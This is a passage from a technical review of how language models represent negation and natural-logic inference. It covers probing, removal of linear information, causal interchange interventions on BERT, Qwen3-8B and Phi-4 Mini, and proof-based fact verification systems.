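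Jumelet and colleagues next compared the probe with the network's output layer, which has a list of weights for each of 50,000 words. The more closely a word's weights match the current vector, the more probable the word becomes. They ranked the words by how similar each word's weights were to the probe's. Eleven words such as "any" and "ever" had a median rank of 9, so the probe and the network's predictions of these words relied on much the same information.

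The probe might therefore have detected only that "any" could come next. To check, the researchers removed every sentence containing one of 40 such expressions from the training text and trained new networks. A probe still reached 95%, so the networks did not need those expressions to learn the distinction. In another experiment, the researchers removed the expressions from one kind of environment at a time. The new networks still gave the expressions a higher probability in the downward version of that environment in 65–89% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

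These experiments are good evidence that the networks grouped environments in a general way, but Jumelet and colleagues never tested an inference. They leave open whether the networks learned which replacements are valid or some other property the environments share. The labels also describe only the local environment of "any", not the direction in the whole sentence.

### Why a readable property may go unused

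Suppose a model's final vector contains two numbers. The first, r, is 1 if the new word is broader and −1 if it is narrower. The second, d, is 1 in an upward position and −1 in a downward one. The correct label is "entailment" exactly when r × d = 1. Suppose also that the model's answer layer does not use d and outputs "entailment" whenever r is 1.

| Edit | r | d | r × d | Correct label | Model's answer |
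|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought a laptop → computer | 1 | 1 | 1 | entailment | entailment |
| bought a computer → laptop | −1 | 1 | −1 | neutral | neutral |
| did not buy a laptop → computer | 1 | −1 | −1 | neutral | entailment |
| did not buy a computer → laptop | −1 | −1 | 1 | entailment | neutral |

A probe would read the direction with 100% accuracy, and the model would still get every downward item wrong.

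Real networks also carry information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. Probes could still predict tense from the models' vectors with 78–83% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with.

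### Removing what the probe reads

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see whether the answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe and deleting the part of each vector that the probe relied on. If h is the vector and w is the list of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

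h′ = h − (w · h)w

The probe now computes the same total for every sentence. A second probe may still find the property elsewhere in the vector, so the researchers repeat the procedure until no new linear probe does better than always choosing the most common option. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

In BERT, removing information about coarse parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while the random control left it at 90%. Removing information about phrase boundaries had no harmful effect, although a probe could read them with about 84% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT did not use phrase boundaries at that stage.

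Natural logic provides a check on this method, because the theory specifies which properties determine the label. Rozanova and colleagues removed them from the start marker's final vector. These are the results for RoBERTa trained on MNLI and HELP, which answered 79.8% of the NLI-XY items correctly before any removal:

| Property removed | Probe before | Probe after | Change in answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
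| word relation | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| direction | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 |
| both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 |
| the correct label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 |

A model that followed natural logic perfectly could also produce the results in the first two rows, so they don't establish that RoBERTa uses neither property. By the final layer, where the properties were removed, such a model might already have stored r × d as a third number. Deleting r or d would then leave that number intact, and the answer layer would need nothing else.

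That explanation does not account for the last row. If no linear probe can recover the correct label, the answer layer should not be able to recover it either, since Rozanova and colleagues describe that layer as linear too. The procedure must have missed information that the answer layer could still use. The researchers suspect that the vector holds the same information in many places, and that the procedure deletes too few directions when a property has only two or three possible values. The usual control, deleting a few random directions, could not reveal the problem because it also had no effect. Elazar and colleagues' finding about phrase boundaries may have the same problem, since each boundary property had only two values.

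Rozanova and colleagues then reversed the procedure, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly when they kept the directions for the word relation, for both properties together or for the label. Keeping only the directions for whether a position is upward or downward was not clearly better than keeping random ones. One would expect this too from a model that had already combined the properties, because a position being downward does not by itself determine the label. But the comparison is noisy, since keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the original accuracy.

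For properties with many values, the procedure instead removes too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with 41 kinds of grammatical relation. The original method deleted 779 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy to 9%, but deleting 779 random directions cut it to 5%. A method based on the average vector for each kind deleted only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79%, compared with 94% for the random control, so the loss was specific to the grammatical information. A fairer test of natural logic could apply such a method at an earlier layer, before the model combines the context's direction with the word relation.

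### Evidence from newer models

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once and produce a vector for each token. Current chatbots are decoders, which write one token at a time and can use only earlier tokens to compute each vector. Most of the probing evidence on the direction of a position still comes from the older encoders and from LSTMs, while work on decoders has concentrated on related properties.

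Linear probes can detect word relations in at least one fairly recent decoder. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put word pairs into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and used different words in the training and test pairs. Choosing among five options, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified up to 75% of the pairs whose second word was broader and 84% of those whose second word was narrower. Probes on the much smaller Pythia-70M identified only 54% and 58%. None of the sentences required an inference, so the scores do not show whether Llama uses these relations to judge entailment.

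Evidence about what a negation governs is weaker. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten solved examples of a task, extracted a vector that summarised the task, and inserted it into prompts without examples. When the task was to find the negative word, the vector recovered 80–90% of the answers that the models got right with examples. When the task was to mark the words that the negation governs, it recovered at most about 50%, and sometimes none. The second task may be harder partly because it requires longer answers. Yanaka and Yamamoto leave the direction of positions to future work.

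Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied how the Pythia and Gemma 3 decoders predict "any" and "ever". They copied internal states between sentences to find which components affected the predictions. They found no single mechanism shared across eight constructions, which counts against the general mechanism that Jumelet and colleagues had proposed for LSTMs. Their method can detect a common mechanism, since it found shared components for another grammatical pattern. Some of the eight constructions, such as questions, are not clearly downward, but sentences with "no", which are, also differed from the rest. Different mechanisms could still produce a similar representation of direction.

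A probe on a newer model can still detect the wrong property. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy. Each type came from a different dataset, so the probe could have been recognising the dataset. When the researchers removed information about the dataset, accuracy fell to chance. But dataset and type coincided exactly, so this would have happened whether or not Qwen represents types of reasoning, and the experiment cannot show whether it does. A probe for direction would be just as uninformative if all its upward sentences came from one dataset and all its downward sentences from another.

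## Changing internal states to test a proposed algorithm

Changing a model's internal state partway through the computation tests whether the answer becomes the one that a proposed algorithm predicts. This test is stricter than probing, which shows that the model's vectors contain some information, or removing that information, which shows at most that the answers get worse without it.

### Swapping one state for another

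An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching internal state of the network. The test has five steps:

1. Write out the algorithm and name its variables.
2. Choose a place in the network, such as one token at one layer, that might hold one of the variables.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and save its state at that place.
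4. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace its state at that place with the saved one and let the rest of the computation continue.
5. Work out what the algorithm would return for the base if the variable had its value from the source, and compare this with the network's output.

The replacement in step 4 is an interchange intervention, or swap. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

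IIA = (number of swaps in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction) / (number of swaps)

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the swap should replace the partial sum 3 with 9 and change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the network does not use that state as the partial sum, even if a probe can read the sum there.

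### A swap with two MoNLI items

The algorithm for MoNLI stores the word relation and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". For example, the base could be the pair "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers", and the source could be the pair "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car".

| Input | Stored word relation | "Not" in the sentence | Answer |
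|---|---|---|---|
| base: plants → flowers | reverse entailment | yes | entailment |
| source: taxi → car | forward entailment | no | entailment |
| base with the source's relation | forward entailment | yes | neutral |

"Plants" is broader than "flowers", so the relation stored for the base input is reverse entailment, which "not" turns into entailment. The swap replaces this stored relation with forward entailment. "Not" turns that into reverse entailment, so the network should now answer "neutral", even though its input sentences have not changed. This pair of inputs is informative because both have the label "entailment". If the chosen state held the final answer instead of the word relation, the swap would leave the output at "entailment".

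Geiger and colleagues ran this test on a BERT model they had fine-tuned on MoNLI's negated items. They considered 36 places, 12 layers at each of three tokens: the start marker and the two exchanged words. Trying every pair of items at every place would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so they tried a random sample at each place. They ran all of the roughly 7 million swaps only at the most promising place, the third layer above the exchanged word in the hypothesis.

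They then looked for sets of items in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. Each set had to contain both word relations, because otherwise the algorithm would never predict a change, and a state that had no effect on the network's output would pass the test. The largest sets had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If swaps had produced random answers, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 items would have been below 10⁻⁸.

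The largest set found has 98 items, under 4% of MoNLI, but every pair in a set has to pass. Even if 95% of all pairs passed and the failures were scattered at random, the largest set would have only about 150 of the 2,678 items. The search also covered only one place in full and used a quick method that can miss larger sets. BERT therefore followed the algorithm on at least some groups of items, and perhaps on many more. The largest set used only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower words, so BERT may have handled some vocabulary this way and not the rest.

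### Sentences with two quantifiers

The 2021 study applied the method to the hard but fair generalization test with two quantifiers, on which ordinary networks had failed. A fine-tuned BERT got 88.5% of the test items right, and an LSTM got 46.3%. Unlike the earlier successful networks, BERT had no built-in pairing of matching phrases. It still needed training on the relations between those phrases, without which its accuracy was 54.5%.

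For these sentences, the natural logic algorithm is a tree. For example, it finds the relation between "stale bread" and "bread", combines that with the quantifiers and the verb, and continues up to the whole sentence. The researchers tested one step of the tree at a time. For each step and each place in the network, they took 1,000 items the network had answered correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs.

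For almost every step, the researchers found a sizeable group of items on which BERT agreed with the algorithm. The groups for the LSTM were much smaller. The location that best matched the relation between the object phrases was in the fourth layer, above the premise's adjective. Probes had detected this relation at nearly every location the researchers tried, but changing the internal state affected the answer as predicted at only a few of them.

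The groups did not cover all the items, so the researchers describe BERT as only partially realizing the tree. Testing each step separately also does not show whether BERT uses several steps together on the same sentence. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), turned the test into a method for training a network so that swaps have the predicted effects. The method is based on the hypothesis that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it fully represented the phrase relations.

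### Learning what to swap

These experiments swapped whole vectors, which transfers all the information they hold. Swapping individual numbers within a vector is more precise, but it assumes each number represents a single variable. Networks often spread one variable over many numbers and use the same numbers for several variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes two internal numbers:

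a = 0.94x − 0.34y

b = 0.34x + 0.94y

The model answers "true" if a + b is more than 1.8, which happens only for x = y = 1. Suppose the base input is x = 0, y = 1 and the source input is x = 1, y = 1. Giving the base the source's value of x should change the answer to "true". In the base, a is −0.34 and b is 0.94. In the source, a is 0.60. Replacing the base's a with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Replacing b instead also leaves the answer "false".

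The network keeps x separate from y along the direction (0.94, 0.34), not in either number alone. Swapping the component along that direction gives a = 0.60 and b = 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the answer changes to "true" as predicted.

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such directions by training. If h_b is the base's vector, h_s is the source's and w is a direction of length 1, the swap produces

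h′ = h_b + (w · h_s − w · h_b)w

This replaces the base's component along w and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Training adjusts w to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's parameters stay fixed. A variable may need many directions, which together span a subspace.

The researchers used DAS on a BERT model that solved MoNLI perfectly. At the start marker in the ninth layer, they found separate subspaces for the word relation and for the presence of "not", with an IIA of 100% on the data used to find them. A search over groups of individual numbers never reached an IIA above 64%.

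Even that perfect score did not show that the subspace contained the relation between the words. The subspace separated almost completely into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 97–98%. At that layer, BERT therefore represented something like "taxi" and "car" rather than the fact that one is narrower than the other. It may have compared the words later or learned the right answer for each pair, and the swaps would succeed in either case. In natural logic, however, the relation is a separate result that different pairs of words can share.

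Another network, by contrast, stored the relation itself. This simple network was trained on two pairs of objects to decide whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found a subspace for whether the first pair matched, and attempts to extract the first object's identity from that subspace did no better than chance.

A search through many directions can also succeed by accident. DAS could not control the output of a small, untrained network that was right only half the time. But IIA rose when the untrained network's hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than its input, because DAS had more random structure to exploit.

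### Can a successful swap be misleading?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a learned swap can produce the predicted answer through a route that the network does not normally use. One example involves a tiny network that copies its input. It turns the input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x). To compute the output, it ignores the first number, doubles the second and adds the third. The second number is always 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third.

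Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base's state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap did not change the third number, even though the output makes it appear to have found where the network stores x. Instead, the swap combined the first number, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with the second, which can affect the output but normally never varies.

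Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside the operation that transforms each token's vector separately, and less common in the main vector that passes from layer to layer. To test a direction, they propose removing the part that later computation cannot use and repeating the swap. If most of the effect disappears, they regard the direction as an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the group that developed DAS, applies the check to the correct direction in the tiny network, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output cannot use leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the correct direction. This happens only because the remaining direction is shorter than the original. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the swap give 5, but the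 misleading direction then passes too. In this network, neither version of the check can distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues looked for misleading directions in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". The directions they found inside the token-by-token operation changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, since a direction in the main vector reached about 70%. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on a measure of how far the model's preference moved. By that measure, lowering the probability of the original name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% effect, even though the answer doesn't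 change. In a second experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

Wu and colleagues recommend training directions on many examples and testing them on new ones. This guards against accidental success, but the misleading direction in the tiny network would pass, because it copies the source's value correctly for every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because such a direction shows something real about how the network responds. That is fair as a description of what happens during a swap, but the concern raised by Makelov and colleagues remains, because a test of reasoning is about how the network computes its answer when nobody intervenes.

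### An algorithm for negation in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) applies DAS to two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. Both are general-purpose decoders, and the researchers did not fine-tune them. Each prompt gives one or three assumptions and a claim, such as the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA". The model has to choose T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, or U if the assumptions don't determine which.

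The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event, with the same subject, verb and object. Set m to 1 if they do and 0 if they do not.
2. Compare their polarities, counting an affirmative sentence as 1 and a negated one as −1. The product of the two is the relative polarity, ρ, which is 1 if the sentences agree and −1 if they differ.
3. Multiply m by ρ. Answer T for 1, F for −1 and U for 0.

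| Assumption | Claim | m | ρ | m × ρ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | 1 | 1 | T |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | F |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | 1 | 1 | T |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | 0 | U |

If there are several assumptions, the algorithm adds up the products. The prompts have at most one matching assumption, so the others contribute nothing.

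Relative polarity compares the two sentences as wholes, so it is different from whether a position is upward or downward. "Nora did not buy a computer" and "Nora did not buy a laptop" agree in polarity, and the first entails the second because "computer" is in a downward position. But this algorithm would answer U because the objects differ. It uses natural logic's idea of negation as an edit between two sentences but does not account for broader and narrower words.

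Of seven open models, only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on all three preliminary tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered T to nearly everything. Qwen3-8B scored 100% when given only the matching assumption and 98.9% when it had to pick that assumption out of three. Phi-4 Mini scored 93.3% and 89.4%. Adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between T and F 37 times as much as making the same change in one of the other assumptions. For Phi-4 Mini, the shift was 15 times as large.

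### Controls for what a swap carries

A swap that changes the answer from T to F could have transferred the claim's polarity, the assumption's polarity, the relative polarity or simply the source's answer. Doan and colleagues chose sources for which these swaps would give different results. For example, to test a subspace for the claim's polarity, they used a base in which both sentences are affirmative and a source in which both are negated. The answer to both prompts is T. Swapping only the claim's polarity should pair an affirmative assumption with a negated claim and change the answer to F. Swapping the relative polarity or the source's answer would leave it at T.

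Swapping the assumption's polarity would also give F, so another control changes only the assumption in the source prompt. The claim's polarity is then the same in both prompts, so swapping it should have no effect. For event matching, some sources had the opposite answer to the one the algorithm predicts after the swap, so a subspace that merely copies the source's answer would fail the test.

The researchers trained 64-dimensional subspaces on prompts about 700 events and tested them on prompts about 150 other events. They tried every second layer at two places: the end of the claim and the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The table gives the IIA at the best layer. Each figure is the lowest across the relevant controls, because an average could be high even if the model failed on one of them.

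| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of prompt | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| event matching | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |
| relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The pattern fits a computation in stages. The two separate polarities are identifiable at the end of the claim but much less so just before the model answers, when it would need only their comparison. The order of the layers is also plausible. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer at the end of the claim was 14 for the claim's polarity, 16 for the assumption's polarity and for matching, and 18 for relative polarity.

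The near-perfect scores for relative polarity are weaker evidence than they seem, because a subspace that held the model's decision between T and F would score just as well. The controls compare only prompts with the same matching state, and when the events match, a relative polarity of 1 always means T and −1 means F.

### Changing two variables at once

The algorithm also predicts that matching and relative polarity work together. To test this, Doan and colleagues began with a base in which no assumption matched the claim, so the answer was U. They took the matching state from one source and the relative polarity from another. The second source had no match either, so its answer was also U. If the two subspaces combine as proposed, the model should answer T or F.

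| Model | Predicted answer | Better of the two single swaps | Both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | F | 0.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | T | 2.8% | 98.5% |
| Phi-4 Mini | F | 0.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini | T | 12.5% | 92.3% |

Each swap alone had little effect, but the two together usually produced the predicted answer. This is the study's best evidence that the models combine intermediate results. Copying a T or F from the source of the relative polarity cannot explain this result, because that source had neither.

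It is less clear whether the second subspace carried the relative polarity. Doan and colleagues tested this by swapping only that subspace into bases whose events matched. The answer should have stayed the same if the source had the same relative polarity as the base, and reversed if it had the opposite one. The table shows how often this happened.

| Source's events | Source's relative polarity | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of prompt | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, end of prompt |
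|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | same | 98.4% | 98.3% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| match | opposite | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| do not match | same | 11.0% | 0.1% | 13.5% | 1.6% |
| do not match | opposite | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

When the source's events did not match, the swap nearly always changed the answer, even if the relative polarity was the same and the answer should not have changed. The training data may explain this. The only sources without a match had the opposite relative polarity, so DAS could succeed by finding directions that change the answer whenever the source has no match. A subspace trained on unmatched sources with both the same and the opposite relative polarity might transfer properly. It is also possible that the models never compute relative polarity when the events differ, since they don't need it to answer U.

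The failure weakens the joint result, because the joint intervention also took the relative polarity from sources without a match. Doan and colleagues therefore conclude that the two subspaces interact, but they do not conclude that the models multiply m by ρ or use the same code for relative polarity everywhere.

They also checked whether the models depend on the subspaces, by replacing their contents with those from randomly chosen prompts. This lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 percentage points more than doing the same to random subspaces of equal size. But it does not answer Makelov and colleagues' objection, because replacing the contents of the misleading direction in the tiny copying network would also ruin the output.

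### Other wordings and natural text

The researchers reused the subspaces, without retraining, on five other forms of negation: "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Swapping relative polarity from a "did not" prompt into a prompt with one of these gave the predicted answer at least 98.3% of the time. "Failed to" contains no negative word, so the subspace responds to more than the word "not".

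The algorithm does not handle quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the algorithm returns U because the subjects differ. It would need a step that applies "no one" to John, which is the kind of step natural logic's treatment of "no" provides.

For natural text, Doan and colleagues used 155 sets of four items from MNLI. The items in each set combine a premise and a hypothesis, each with or without negation, and the correct answers are T, F, F and T. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the items right but all four in only 54.8% of the sets. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%.

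Swaps still had some of the predicted effects on these sentences. At the end of the prompt, swapping in the opposite relative polarity gave the predicted answer in 83.2% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 65.3% for Phi-4 Mini. At the end of the claim, the rates were only 25.9% and 36.9%, although both models had exceeded 99% there on the artificial sentences. The subspace transferred best just before the model answered, where it is hardest to distinguish a comparison of polarities from the decision about the answer.

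### Building a negated concept or suppressing the original

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a different use of "not". Its prompts have the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the model must assign "mammal" a higher probability than "frog". The paper compares two mechanisms. In suppression, the model promotes words for animals, then demotes those related to amphibians. In construction, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes suitable answers.

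Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B found that the models process negation mainly by constructing a representation of the negated phrase, and to a lesser extent by suppressing the original concept. When a prompt negates "amphibian", attention first carries information about "not" to the position of that word. Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of the combined phrase to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of the prompts, the middle layers' contribution favoured words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". They also suppressed the original concept, but less strongly.

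Neither mechanism reverses a relation between two words, as the MoNLI algorithm does. The tasks may require different computations, since completing a phrase requires finding a suitable word and judging entailment requires comparing two sentences. A model could have a good mechanism for one task and a poor one for the other.

The models' answers were much worse than one would expect from these mechanisms. In the table, sensitivity is the share of prompts for which adding the negation moves the odds towards the correct negated answer, even if the other answer remains more likely. The last column gives accuracy on the negated prompts after Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers so that the last token could attend only to itself and the first token.

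| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated, later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the models were near chance on negated prompts, although they almost always responded to the negation. Disabling later attention raised every model's score by 8 to 21 points. The researchers conclude that attention in those layers follows a shortcut, promoting "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian". They chose the layer that worked best for each model on the same prompts, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. About a third of the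 answers were still wrong, so later attention cannot be the only problem.

### A procedure and a shortcut in one model

These results suggest that one model can contain both a procedure for negation and a shortcut that is unaffected by it. This is possible because each layer adds its contribution to the same running vector, and the answer depends on the total. Suppose the procedure adds 2 points to the score of "mammal" when the prompt contains "not" and to "frog" otherwise, while the shortcut always adds 3 points to "frog". Then "frog" leads by 5 points without "not" and by 1 point with it. The model therefore answers the negated prompt incorrectly, but removing the shortcut would make it answer "mammal".

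In such a model, a successful swap of the negation state would change the lead from 1 point to 5 and leave the answer at "frog". If the algorithm predicted a new answer, this would count as a failure under IIA. Measuring how far the preference moves would reveal the procedure, but Wu and colleagues are right that such a measure can also make a negligible effect look large, so it is safer to report both IIA and the change in preference.

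The choice of items also affects which of the two an experiment finds. Doan and colleagues' prompts use names and invented places, so a model has few associations to follow, and Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on them. Zhou and colleagues' prompts set a strong association against the correct answer, and a Qwen3 model was right on only 56% of those that contained a negation. The 2021 study of BERT tested only items that the network had answered correctly, so its results do not cover BERT's mistakes.

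Finding the parts of a model that affect negation is weaker evidence for a proposed algorithm than swapping internal states and getting the answer the algorithm predicts. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) found that a few attention heads, mainly in layers 4 to 6, had the most influence on negation in the small version of GPT-2. But disabling these heads moved the measure of negation in one direction on the researchers' own sentences and in the other on an outside dataset, so it is hard to say what the heads compute.

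Such parts may not be specific to one task either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Disabling a task's own components reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's components, depending on how they chose the components. Individual neurons were more task-specific, but few recurred from one example of a task to the next.

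A swap experiment for natural logic could guard against these problems by using prompts in which a familiar association favours the wrong label, and by including reversals without a negative word, such as the one in "Every student with a laptop passed". The algorithm would then predict which swaps should change the label, and a subspace that responded only to "not" would fail the test.

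## Making the answer depend on a written proof

The swap experiments test for natural logic in networks that weren't built to use it. Engineers can also build a system that has to derive its answer from written natural logic steps. A neural model chooses the steps, and a fixed rule computes the answer from them. Most such systems check facts by comparing a claim with evidence and returning "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". These verdicts correspond to the NLI labels, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

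### From spans to a verdict

*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) illustrates the method with a claim that Anne Rice was born in New Jersey and evidence that she was born in New Orleans. The system pairs each span of the claim with a span of the evidence and gives each pair a natural logic relation, read from the evidence to the claim. The relations then go into a finite-state automaton, which moves between a few states by fixed rules. It starts in "supported", and its final state is the verdict.

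| Evidence | Claim | Relation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Rice | Anne Rice | equivalence | supported |
| Born | was born | equivalence | supported |
| in New Orleans | in New Jersey | alternation | refuted |

The automaton's rules follow from the join table:

| Current state | equivalence | forward | reverse | negation | alternation | independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
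| supported | supported | supported | not enough | refuted | refuted | not enough |
| refuted | refuted | not enough | refuted | supported | not enough | not enough |
| not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough |

These systems replace the rare cover relation with independence. Three states are then enough, as long as an indeterminate join counts as "not enough information".

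The automaton takes the relations as written, without a projection step. Suppose the evidence is "No student bought a computer" and the claim is "No student bought a laptop". The evidence supports the claim, but the relation from "a computer" to "a laptop" is reverse entailment, so the automaton returns "not enough information". To get the right verdict, the model would have to write forward entailment for that pair or treat a longer part of the sentence as one span.

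### Three fact-checkers

In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) trained a transformer to write the whole proof. At each step, the model can only copy the next part of the claim, copy a span of the evidence, or write a relation. They trained it on proofs for about 145,000 claims from FEVER, a collection of claims that annotators made by altering facts from Wikipedia. No such proofs existed, so the researchers generated them with a program that used WordNet and other databases. The program discarded any sequence of relations that did not lead to the known verdict, which usually left two candidates. When the researchers chose between these arbitrarily, the trained system was right on 58% of FEVER's development claims. Accuracy rose to 80% when they based the choice on records of how the annotators had altered each fact.

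QA-NatVer needs only 32 claims with hand-written proofs. It checks for each relation by prompting a language model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether "in New Jersey" excludes "in New Orleans". It also tries merging neighbouring spans. For example, "was incapable" and "of writing" are hard to compare separately with evidence that someone wrote four books, but the merged phrase clearly conflicts with it.

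In *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024) used no training proofs. They prompted Llama 3 8B to split the claim, find the matching evidence and answer ten differently worded questions about each relation.

| System | Training claims with proofs | Accuracy on FEVER | Average accuracy on four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | about 145,000 | 78.5% | 52.9% |
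| QA-NatVer with Flan-T5 | 32 (64 for the last column) | 70.3% | 57.3% |
| zero-shot system | none | not tested | 59.9% |

With only 32 training claims, ProoFVer scored 36% on FEVER, little better than guessing among three verdicts. Its large training set helped much less on the other four datasets, which include claims about climate, science and public health. The systems use different language models, so the last column does not compare the methods alone. A fairer comparison for the zero-shot system is the same Llama model answering without a proof. That model averaged 62.7%, about 3 points more than the zero-shot system, although the proofs helped on two of the four datasets.

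The researchers also judged the proofs in different ways. Krishna and colleagues asked people to predict ProoFVer's verdict, and people were right 82% of the time when they saw the proof and 69% when they saw only the claim and the retrieved evidence. This measures how well people can follow a proof to its verdict, which they could do even if the steps were wrong. Aly and colleagues had annotators check the relations in proofs for 20 claims. The annotators judged 88% of QA-NatVer's relations correct and 63% of ProoFVer's, although the fully trained ProoFVer gives more accurate verdicts. Strong and colleagues evaluated their system by its verdicts.

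### What the design guarantees

In all three systems, the relations in the proof completely determine the verdict. A reader who disputes one relation can change it and work out the new verdict by hand. The developers call the proofs faithful for this reason, but they are guaranteed to be faithful only in the last stage, from the relations to the verdict. The relations themselves may be wrong, and the model may have chosen them for reasons that do not appear in the proof.

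Two wrong relations can lead to the right verdict, as in this alternative proof about Anne Rice:

| Evidence | Claim | Correct relation | Relation in the bad proof | State in the bad proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Rice | Anne Rice | equivalence | alternation | refuted |
| Born | was born | equivalence | equivalence | refuted |
| in New Orleans | in New Jersey | alternation | reverse entailment | refuted |

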